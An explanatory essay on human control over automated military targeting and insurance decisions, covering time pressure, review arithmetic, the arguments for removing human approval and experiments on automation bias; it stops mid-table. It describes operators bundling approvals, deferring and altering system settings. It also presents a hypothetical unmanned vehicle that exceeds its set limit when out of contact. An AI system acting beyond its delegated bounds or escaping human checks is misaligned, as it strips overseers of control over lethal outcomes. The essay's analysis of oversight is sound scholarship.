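# Human Control, Speed and Data Volume in Military and Other High-Stakes Automated Decisions

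## What human control is, and how speed and data volume strain it

Human control over an automated system is a person's power to decide what the system does or to stop it. It has long been an issue in aviation and industry, but much of the present debate concerns weapons. Armed forces use software that searches drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images for possible targets, and missile defences that can fire without an order. Banks, insurers and computer network operators rely on programs that work in a similar way. In all these fields, machines can sort more data than people can check, and reach results before people can check them. Some military writers conclude that gaining speed means giving up some control. Their critics reply that users create much of the time pressure themselves.

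In early 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined. An algorithm compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests that Cigna accepted for it and flagged the mismatches. Doctors formally decided every case, but they signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One rejected claim was for a $350 blood test that an outside reviewer later found necessary. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

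### Where the person stands

Engineers and officers describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, selects an action and carries it out. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used the loop to sort robotic weapons into three classes, and the terms are still used. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. The crew of a remotely piloted drone, for example, must order the missile's release. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor halts it. With a human out of the loop, no one can intervene in time once the system has started. Some artillery shells already work this way, searching a patch of ground after launch for the heat of a vehicle engine and striking the first match.

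These labels describe a system's design, which may call for more control than a person can exercise in practice. A supervisor who has two seconds to press a stop button is on the loop in name only. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" even with a human on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most widely cited official definition comes from a US Defense Department directive and depends on whether a system can do this "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch and IHRC, Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, pointed out (2013) that the directive's term also covers weapons with a human supervisor who can stop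 the attack.

A decision support system, by contrast, is software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Cigna's program was one. Because these systems keep a human in the loop by design, they long drew less attention from lawyers and diplomats than autonomous weapons did. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that they deserve as much. If the person who approves a recommendation has no chance to examine it, the approval adds little more than a signature.

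### What makes control "meaningful"

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note was less categorical, describing an unmanned aircraft that fires based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" away, and as lawful if the system assessed the legal principles properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the small British campaign group Article 36, discussed this difference. The group observed that nobody imagines a weapon for which no human sets any part of the mission, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

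In 2013, the group Article 36 named three requirements: the operator must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, must start the attack by a positive action, and must be accountable for what follows. Later that year, its paper *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) added that having a person in or on the loop is not enough by itself, since an operator could press a fire button whenever a light comes on and know nothing else. Article 36 (2016) added that the technology must be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users, that human judgement must be applied while the information is still fresh, and that a system that runs for a long time may need a way to stop it.

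Writers outside the weapons debate have stressed the authority to refuse. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) apply the idea to medicine and driverless cars, arguing that people must be able to reject or change a system's output in crucial decisions, and that the change must take effect. But formal authority may have little effect in practice. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrules the machine takes the blame personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the machine.

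This literature suggests that human control is meaningful when a person has the information, time and authority to change the outcome, and is accountable for it. The Cigna doctors had the authority, and their names were on the letters, but they had neither the patient's file nor the time to read it.

The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify what is being controlled. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over a weapon and others meant control over certain of its functions. The difference grows with the volume of targets. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets with one signature has exercised some control, but hardly over each of the hundred attacks. Article 36 feared that as machines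 take on more, commanders may come to treat a wide and long operation as one "attack" that needs one legal judgement.

Writers also disagree about when control must be exercised. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, rejects the view that somebody must be able to intervene while the weapon operates. He draws a comparison with a thermostat. Whoever sets it in the morning controls the room's temperature all day, even if the dial is out of reach until the next morning. Similarly, he argues, a commander who fixes the permitted targets and the limits of a mission keeps meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can recall. Article 36 had partly agreed in 2013, accepting that a small, fixed area and a short period of operation let a commander know what else the weapon might hit. It also warned that a tractor or a school bus can give off the same heat as an armoured vehicle.

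If Wood is right, speed and control conflict less than they seem to, because a person can spend an hour setting the limits of a machine that then acts in milliseconds. But those limits remain suitable only while the surroundings stay as the planner expected. A room with a thermostat changes slowly, and nobody in it is trying to deceive the sensor. Control in advance is therefore easier to defend for an empty stretch of sea than for a town.

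Others would replace the phrase altogether. Hepworth and colleagues prefer "meaningful human command", modelled on an officer who sets the purpose and limits and leaves execution to subordinates. The United States speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment". On 4 September 2026, a UN group of government experts adopted by consensus a report that requires control and human judgement, its chair told a preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference* of the convention on certain conventional weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has kept the older wording, which appears in the full title of its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

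### Where the shortage of time comes from

Military planners call the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result the kill chain. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described a more general cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). He held that a side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Software most easily shortens the search for targets. Suppose the search once took a day and now takes a minute. A twenty-minute check, which used to be a small part of the total time, is now nearly all of it, so a commander who wants to go even faster will try to shorten the check next.

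Amoroso and colleagues write that a commander's shortage of time may be inherent in the situation or induced by superiors who press people to work at the machine's pace. A nuclear missile leaves inherently little time, because it typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch and the defender cannot lengthen its flight. Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's use of target-recommending software in Gaza, as the magazines +972 and Local Call reported it. According to the magazines, automation raised the output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. An anonymous military source told them that superiors judged the staff by the number of targets they produced, and a source in a later report spoke of about 20 seconds for each approval.

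Time pressure is inherent when physics or an enemy's attack sets the limit, and induced when an organisation creates it through its own orders, quotas or choice of tempo. The pressure at Cigna was induced. Nothing about the bills required a decision in 1.2 seconds, but ProPublica found that the company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared.

Imposed and chosen time pressure can occur together. If a rocket crew will drive off in ten minutes, that limits the time for deciding whether to attack it, but does not affect how many other targets a headquarters chooses to process that day. Fear of a faster enemy is harder to classify. The enemy's speed may be real, but a military still chooses whether to match it and in which tasks.

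Both kinds of pressure increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Experimenters have studied it in aviation and other fields where time is short. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that it occurs because the recommendation is already on the screen, while the evidence against it takes effort to find, and people in a hurry tend to treat what they can see as all there is. They also doubt that faster machines will simply give people more time to decide. If a false alarm could be catastrophic, somebody has to verify the alarm, which may use up the time saved.

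### The arithmetic of review

How much time a reviewer has for each recommendation is a matter of division:

seconds per item = 3,600 × reviewers × hours ÷ items

This simple model uses invented numbers. Ten reviewers on duty for 24 hours, which in practice takes about thirty people working in shifts, have 864,000 seconds between them. They can spend a little over 14 minutes on each item if there are 1,000 to check, but under 22 seconds if there are 40,000.

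Review capacity is the number of recommendations that the available people can check properly in a given period. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the same ten reviewers can handle 1,440 items a day. If 2,000 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 560 a day and reaches 3,920 after a week. It will keep growing until someone increases the number of reviewers to fourteen, slows the intake, filters it, or shortens the check.

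Some of these remedies are easier than others. New reviewers need money and training. Slowing the intake gives up some of the output the organisation bought the machine to produce. A filter is usually another program, and nobody sees the items it wrongly discards unless someone checks a sample. Shortening the check has no immediately visible drawback, and reviewers can do it without an order. Letting items wait is a problem in war because information about a target goes out of date.

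Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 rejections, at 1.2 seconds each. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, the full-time work of about 156 doctors for two months. The former executive who developed the system told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors, and called that inefficient.

When reviewers fall behind, unchecked items wait if the system has a human in the loop. But a system with a human on the loop acts unless somebody stops it, so a shortage of reviewers leads directly to unsupervised action.

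The cost of a hurried check shows in the number of mistakes that get through it:

expected errors that pass = items × error rate × (1 − share of errors the check catches)

The last term falls as the check gets shorter. In the table, ten reviewers work around the clock and the machine is wrong in one case out of ten. The shares caught are again made up for illustration.

| Items per day | Seconds per item | Wrong recommendations | Share the check catches | Errors that pass |
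|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 864 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 86 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 40,000 | 22 | 4,000 | 20% | 3,200 |

Forty times as many items produce 320 times as many uncaught errors, because there are more mistakes and less time to catch each one. A more accurate machine can offset this. But if the check still catches only a fifth of mistakes, the machine could be wrong only once in 3,200 cases to get back to ten uncaught errors a day at the highest volume.

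The model does not count the additional correct recommendations that a fast system produces, or the correct ones that a reviewer rejects by mistake. It also gives every item the same review time, whereas a sensible team would pass obvious cases quickly and spend an hour on a doubtful one, if it had a reliable way to tell them apart. Finally, the model treats time as the only thing a reviewer lacks, but a reviewer who sees only the machine's own summary may catch no more errors in 14 minutes than in 22 seconds.

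## The argument that human control must give way, and the replies

When reviewers cannot keep up with a machine, an organisation can hire more of them, slow the machine down, or stop requiring a person's approval. Some officers, officials and scholars propose the last option. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, predicted that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and that too much data would keep people from intervening. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, reviewed earlier military operations and concluded that such forecasts were exaggerated.

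Writers have given at least five reasons for reducing human control: some threats leave no time for it, there is too much data for people to read, human approval has already become a formality, an enemy will not wait, and machines apply rules more consistently than people under stress. Each argument has its own premises, and some justify far more automation than others, though writers often treat them as one.

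### Threats that outrun a person

A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 200 metres a second covers 100 metres in half a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a flash of light, so a tank crew doesn't have time to recognise the grenade, think about it and order a shot at it. Active protection systems, which shoot down such grenades just before they hit, therefore fire without waiting for the crew. Wood lists them with anti-missile weapons and some network defences as systems that must act without human oversight to work at all. Wood adds that a rule requiring direct human control over every individual attack would prohibit them, although hardly anyone objects to them.

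This argument is hard to answer when physics leaves people too little time to act, but it covers few cases. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points out that automated air defences work only within narrow limits, following parameters that a person has set beforehand. They also shoot at something that is already on its way. People deciding whether to bomb a parked lorry do not face a half-second limit. Even when a defence must fire by itself, people have time to decide when to switch it on and whether to do so near an airport.

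### More data than people can read

According to Common Dreams (2020), American strategists argue that sensor data is growing exponentially while battles speed up, so people can barely keep track of events and machines must take over some of the work of senior commanders. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese military writing, noted that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had also found it hard to process the data that resulted from putting information technology into its forces.

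The premise is sound, but people can keep control of the attacks without reading all the data. A program can search a million images and pass on twenty, and a headquarters still chooses how many attacks to make. Analysts can also spend the time saved on checking. Suppose an analyst used to spend eight hours finding a target and twenty minutes checking it. If software cuts the search to ten minutes, the analyst can check for two hours and still finish in about a quarter of the original time.

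A faster search also does not have to speed up every later step. If an aircraft needs 90 minutes to reach the target, a reviewer can do the check during the flight without delaying anything. Removing the check saves time only when everyone else is waiting for it.

Summers concedes that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but argues that they should redesign it. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay with people, and to use the technology that speeds up targeting to improve the checking too. For instance, a program might search for evidence against each proposed target and show it to the reviewer.

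More time will not help much if the reviewer has nothing to compare the recommendation with. Wood warns that a recommendation that arrives first influences how the person judges everything they consider afterwards. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that oversight is plausible if people have their own sources of information, but may be illusory if they have only the machine's information. The saved hours are therefore best used to get information from a second source, such as another drone flight or a call to somebody who knows the street.

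### Approval as a formality

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, have made the most detailed case that human control is becoming a fiction. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), their essay in the college's online journal, disputes the official American view that people and machines are good at different things and so will do better together than either would alone. Hill and Gerras argue that people can spoil a fast system by being slow, however good their judgement.

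They describe the decline in three steps. First, more sensors, masses of unmanned weapons and closer links between them create a demand for fast, complex decisions. Each delay makes the next decision more out of date, so delays compound. Second, the people making these decisions become a bottleneck. They get tired and overloaded, and decide badly, late or not at all. Third, these people look for a way out, and they improvise because everyone who might help is just as busy and military culture discourages giving up.

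Hill and Gerras expect three kinds of improvisation:

- **Bundling.** The operator approves many recommendations at once. The system still has a human in the loop on paper, but it now works as if the human were on the loop, since the machine settles the individual cases.
- **Deference.** The operator accepts each recommendation without the scrutiny that procedure requires. Their example is the 20-second approval of targets in Gaza.
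- **Altered settings.** The operator changes the system without permission, perhaps by marking decisions as less urgent, extending deadlines, hiding detail, or letting the machine handle more cases alone.

All three relieve the pressure immediately but cause problems later. Hill and Gerras draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small faults spread quickly through a system because its parts depend closely on one another. If one operator lowers the priority of a decision, others who were relying on it may act too early or too late, without knowing why.

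Hill and Gerras think that people are left with at best an "illusion of human control". They think weapons able to kill without human approval are probably inevitable, and that a machine designed to weigh the risks to people might even choose more humanely than a person using a decision aid. They cite an experiment by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people saw job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them.

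The evidence for this prediction is thin, consisting of some testimony, some psychology and an analogy. But the prediction is plausible, given that Cigna's doctors were both bundling and deferring.

The essay's diagnosis is stronger than its conclusion. If approval has become a formality, an organisation can abolish it or send each reviewer fewer cases. Hill and Gerras rule out the second remedy by assuming that nobody can slow the "decision clock", but their own analogy suggests otherwise. In the television comedy that gives the essay its title, two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up, and they hide the ones they miss in their mouths and hats. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. This is induced time pressure, which the supervisor could have ended by slowing the belt had she known the women could not keep up. A military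 headquarters could detect the same problem by recording how long each approval takes.

Some of their fellow teachers at the War College are also less ready to hand over decisions. On a War Room (2026) podcast, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf drew on many wargames to argue that AI processes data well and speeds up staff work but cannot master command. They worried about machines rushing people into decisions.

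### An enemy who does not wait

A commander who slows automated decisions to keep them under human control may lose to one who does not. Frank Kendall said as Secretary of the US Air Force, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," a remark Hill and Gerras quote in the last essay of their series. Major General Rupert Jones told a British conference that the side that decides faster will probably gain the momentum even if its decisions are imperfect, according to Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu called having someone in the loop at such speeds "a choice to lose".

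Hill and Gerras expect Russia and China to develop weapons that kill without human approval. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations, their rulers have reason to fear their own soldiers, and neither wants the United States to get ahead.

Chinese military writing supports this only in part. Kania found that some PLA thinkers foresaw a battlefield "singularity", a point at which the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. Commanders would then move from in the loop to on the loop, keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. But Kania doubted that the PLA had reached any consensus on this. Its commanders also like to centralise decisions and even direct small units themselves, which could make them reluctant to delegate to a machine. Hill and Gerras think distrust of soldiers favours automation, but the same distrust may extend to software.

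Later studies also describe a cautious debate. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, most Chinese writers expect people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines in tactical fighting, though a minority disagrees. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes AI-enabled command as a long way off. Kania also found that Chinese strategists followed American programmes closely because they feared falling behind, so each military can cite the other's plans as a reason to hurry.

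Hill and Gerras appeal to "simple game theory" but do not write out a game. In the game below, two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep a human check on their attacks or remove it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The values are invented, and *c* is what a side loses through errors that its own check would have caught.

| | B keeps the check | B removes the check |
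|---|---|---|
| A keeps the check | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − *c* |
| A removes the check | 4 − *c*, 0 | 2 − *c*, 2 − *c* |

If such errors do no harm (*c* = 0), A should remove its check whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its own check, and 2 instead of 0 if B does not. The same is true for B, so both remove their checks and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each by keeping them. This prisoner's dilemma is the situation the competition argument describes.

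Now suppose the loss from errors, *c*, is 1.5. If the rival has kept its check, a side that removes its own gets 2.5 instead of 3, so neither side wants to go first. If the rival has already removed its check, removing yields 0.5 and keeping yields 0. Each side therefore does best by copying the other, and the outcome depends on what each believes the other will do. If *c* rises above 2, keeping the check is better whatever the rival does. If two automated forces could set each other off by accident, the payoffs in the bottom right-hand cell would be even lower.

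So the argument assumes that speed outweighs accuracy. Sometimes it does, but errors can hurt even a commander who cares only about winning. Summers observes that even a lawful strike can anger a third party whose support a settlement requires, split a coalition, or lose the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence. A mistaken strike can do all of that and also waste the weapon. Suppose two forces have 300 missiles each. One fires 100 a day, and 60% of them hit genuine targets. The other takes longer to check its targets and fires 50 a day, of which 90% hit genuine targets. After three days the faster force leads by 180 hits to 135, but it has no missiles left. The slower force draws level on the fourth day and finishes with 270 hits, so the faster force comes out ahead only if the war ends within three days.

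The argument also assumes that neither side can verify the other's restraint. Verification can help when rivals face each other for years, though it would not help in a single round with *c* = 0, because A would gain by cheating even a rival it knew to be honest. Suppose each side promises to keep its check until it catches the other cheating, and then to remove the check for good. A side that cheats gains 1 a round until the other finds out and loses 1 a round from then on. If both value each round at 90% of the one before, neither gains overall by cheating as long as discovery takes no more than six rounds.

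Violations of an arms control agreement would be hard to detect. Inspectors can count missile silos, but moving a person from in the loop to on the loop may take only a change of setting. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded operators to make changes like this on their own. Hill and Gerras doubt that arms control can stop the development of such weapons, but they still want it as a way to prevent a costly arms race. They argue that the United States must have the weapons before anyone will negotiate with it.

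### Machines as better rule-followers

A machine might make fewer mistakes than a person even when there is no enemy or deadline. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers who see a white van must judge whether it is the threat from its movements, its timing and whatever looks out of place. Santoro says that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, they can in principle go into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He responds to the objection that war is too varied for any model by saying that a situation too strange for the model will probably be too strange for a tired operator too.

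Any system for judging vans will miss some real threats and attack some innocent people, and reducing one error increases the other. Santoro wants governments to fix the balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement. One can write the choice as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the van carries a bomb, *M* the harm of letting a real bomb through, and *F* the harm of attacking an innocent van. Attacking then does less expected harm than waiting only if

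*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If the two harms count equally, the threshold is 50%. If a government regards killing the innocent as nine times as bad as the other harm, the threshold is 90%. A machine will apply either threshold consistently at any hour, but a frightened soldier may not.

However, setting the threshold beforehand does not determine *p*. Suppose a program flags 95% of vans that carry bombs and 5% of those that do not. In a town with 1,000 white vans, one of them carrying a bomb, it will flag about 50 innocent vans, and the chance that any flagged van has the bomb is about 2%. If other intelligence narrows the search to 20 vans, that chance rises to 50%. Somebody therefore has to know which situation applies.

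Santoro would keep people as monitors to watch for signs that the system is drifting from its expected behaviour. This can catch a lasting fault, but slowly. Suppose that 5% of strikes normally hit the wrong target, that a fault raises this to 15%, and that the monitors raise an alarm at three wrong strikes in 20. Even if they learn at once which strikes were wrong, they have a 40% chance of missing the fault in the first 20 strikes after it begins. A person who checks each target might have stopped some of the wrong strikes if they knew something the system did not. Santoro's case against overrides concerns an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", but a soldier who can telephone the local police can get more information than that.

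Dear goes further than Santoro and argues that not delegating to a machine becomes unethical once it passes the tests set by the law of armed conflict more reliably than people do. These tests include whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist on the same panel, replied that a machine would need extremely reliable and up-to-date data to replace human judgement, and that many systems are not good enough. Hill and Gerras accept that testing could settle part of this dispute, and want machines proven against the best human experts in simulated battles.

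Tests can measure whether a machine recognises a tank, but they are less useful for deciding whether to strike it. Summers takes this question from British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser says whether it should. No fixed rule answers the policy adviser's question, because the answer depends on what allies, enemies and local people will do next, so consistency is worth less here.

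### Control exercised in advance

Santoro places the main human decision in the design of the system, before anyone uses it. If Wood is right that people can exercise control in advance, he has answered all five arguments at once. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks control requires a person only in the policy loop.

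People can limit a weapon's range and payload. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a tower block. People can also make the weapon switch itself off after an hour, and limit where and when it attacks. They can specify what counts as a target, require several sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must not strike.

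Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or sends it at night, when farmers are asleep but tanks are still deployed. Wood compares a commander whose weapon hits a bulldozer despite these precautions to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting, aware that civilians might be inside. The soldier controlled the grenade but not all of its effects.

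Wood therefore distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which the person lets do the deciding. A weapon that nobody can recall may be will-extending, because its user had to think about targets, bystanders and limits before launch. Decision support software may be will-offloading, even though a person approves every strike, if that person has stopped thinking and merely defers. On this view, the weapon's user may have more control than the person approving strikes, and a human's position in the loop is a poor guide to who is in control.

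Wood assumes that users act in good faith, requires them to understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, and excludes systems that keep learning in the field. He also accepts that precautions must increase with the distance and time between launch and impact.

This may redefine control rather than preserve it. Wood's commander does well by the usual tests of meaningful control until launch, because he or she has plenty of time, can change everything, and answers for the result. After launch, the commander can no longer change the plan, and the information behind it starts to age. Suppose that in each hour there is a 2% chance that a civilian vehicle enters the area. Over 24 hours, the chance of at least one such vehicle is about 38%. The difference between control at launch and control at impact hardly matters for a grenade in flight for three seconds, but it matters a great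 deal for a weapon that searches all day.

Wood uses the word "control" broadly in one example, writing that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it and is using it with gross negligence. This is hard to reconcile with his demand that users be able to foresee the results. It also reduces control to starting the process and being to blame for it, whereas those who coined the phrase wanted somebody to be able to prevent the harm. Control in advance can also prevent harm, but only harm that the planner thought of.

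"Meaningful human command" goes a step further by having the commander state a purpose instead of setting legalistic limits, as Wood's commander does. Devitt introduced the term in 2023, proposing instructions modelled on the directives that patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, the way officers delegate to subordinates. Within the commander's intent, the machine may use "disciplined initiative" and even pass parts of the task to other machines.

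In their fictional example, an unmanned vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3% and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but there is no signal, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

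Hepworth and colleagues present the episode as mission command working properly, and a human driver would probably have done the same. But the commander had asked for a say in exactly this situation and did not get one, because the approval came when the vehicle was already on the new route. They acknowledge that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, which leaves the commander with confidence based on testing. They also hold the military unit as a whole accountable, which is less definite than naming a person who must answer for an attack.

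In an evacuation, the machine's initiative may save a life, and the commander can still order it to turn round once the signal returns. An armed vehicle with the same permission might lose contact and follow a target beyond its assigned area because the commander intended the target to be destroyed. If it has fired by the time the message arrives, approval can settle who takes responsibility but cannot change the outcome. A commander could prevent this by making the boundary absolute and ordering the weapon to stop whenever it loses contact. That would restore control in advance but remove some of the initiative that the command model is meant to provide.

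## Do people catch the machine's errors? Experimental evidence

Human approval takes time, so it is worth requiring only if the person improves the result. Reviewers can accept wrong advice, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject correct advice, which they call algorithm aversion. Experimenters have measured both, but mostly with civilians and on tasks that are easier to score than choosing a target.

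### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used certain features to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most test rounds, a supposed team member, either an algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

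Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew the least about AI, peaked at 25% for those with intermediate knowledge, and fell to 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, and they always came last, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

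About half of the advice was right, so switching was not necessarily an error. Most participants could hardly tell right advice from wrong. With no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. The experiment therefore mainly shows how people treat advice they cannot check. More skilled participants relied on the advice less. Those with a perfect practice score switched for an algorithm 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

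Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians in this sample barely distinguished between the two.

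Kahn and her colleagues think that military education helps, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task in practice, where they got 77% correct, compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical adjustment accounts for that difference, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who choose a military academy. Also, the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

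The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the civilians in 45.1%, but both figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only cases where the algorithm contradicted the participant, and they counted everyone who did not switch as rejecting the advice. But they report 516 trials for the cadets, close to the total number of easier rounds with algorithmic advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

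### Who is checking, and whether the machine is better

Other experiments also suggest that skill and motivation matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing their own kind of work. Five of the nine that found it used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by hurrying. Where experts did show the bias on a realistic task, it was much weaker. These results are encouraging for trained analysts, although a quota can also give them a reason to hurry.

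*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 to test whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. On average, the combination beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in tasks where participants chose between options, as a reviewer of targets does. Combinations did better at creating content, such as text.

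Whether people and machines did better together depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the machine 73%, and the two together 90%. People who knew the birds could also tell when the machine was wrong, whereas people who could not recognise a fake review overruled the machine when it was right.

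These averages support Santoro's case against last-minute human overrides, but only where the machine is the better judge and the person has no information the machine lacks. They also count every mistake equally, so a reviewer who delays ten valid attacks and stops an attack on a hospital lowers the accuracy score, even though most governments would want to keep that reviewer.

### How long it takes to understand a situation

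Unlike a reviewer who receives one recommendation at a time, a supervisor on the loop may have watched a system work correctly for an hour before having to step in. Researchers have studied this problem closely in cars that drive themselves and then ask the driver to take over.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been watching the road took a median of about 4.6 seconds, and those who had been reading took a median of about 6.1 seconds. The slowest needed more than 25 seconds. A safe design has to allow for slow drivers as well as typical ones.

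A driver can also take the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. Accuracy improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and judgements of the other cars' relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. By that measure, a proposed five-second minimum for human review would be too short even to take in the traffic on a three-lane road.

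The driving results apply best to a person supervising an automatic defence, who must look up, read a display and decide whether to press stop. Military operators have more training than ordinary drivers and may be more alert, so they could be faster. But a radar screen shows less than a windscreen, and an enemy may be trying to make it misleading. Driving times are at best a lower limit for choosing a ground target, because an analyst looking at a house from above cannot see who is inside the way a driver can see an obstacle.

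Workload also makes errors harder to catch. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises, each with 41 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on the kinds of answer that the system tended to misjudge. The workshops were small, but they suggest how reviewers might use limited time if someone tells them where a system tends to err.

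### The US Air Force's planning exercises

The most direct military comparisons come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of exercises in Las Vegas. Software teams have up to two weeks to build a tool for one step of managing an air battle, and serving battle managers then try it in a simulated fight. The table gives the main results for 2025.

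| Exercise | Step | People alone | With the software | Quality of the machine's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Identify possible actions | Baseline | Team decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions; error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | About 70% valid for one tool; error rate officially similar to people's |
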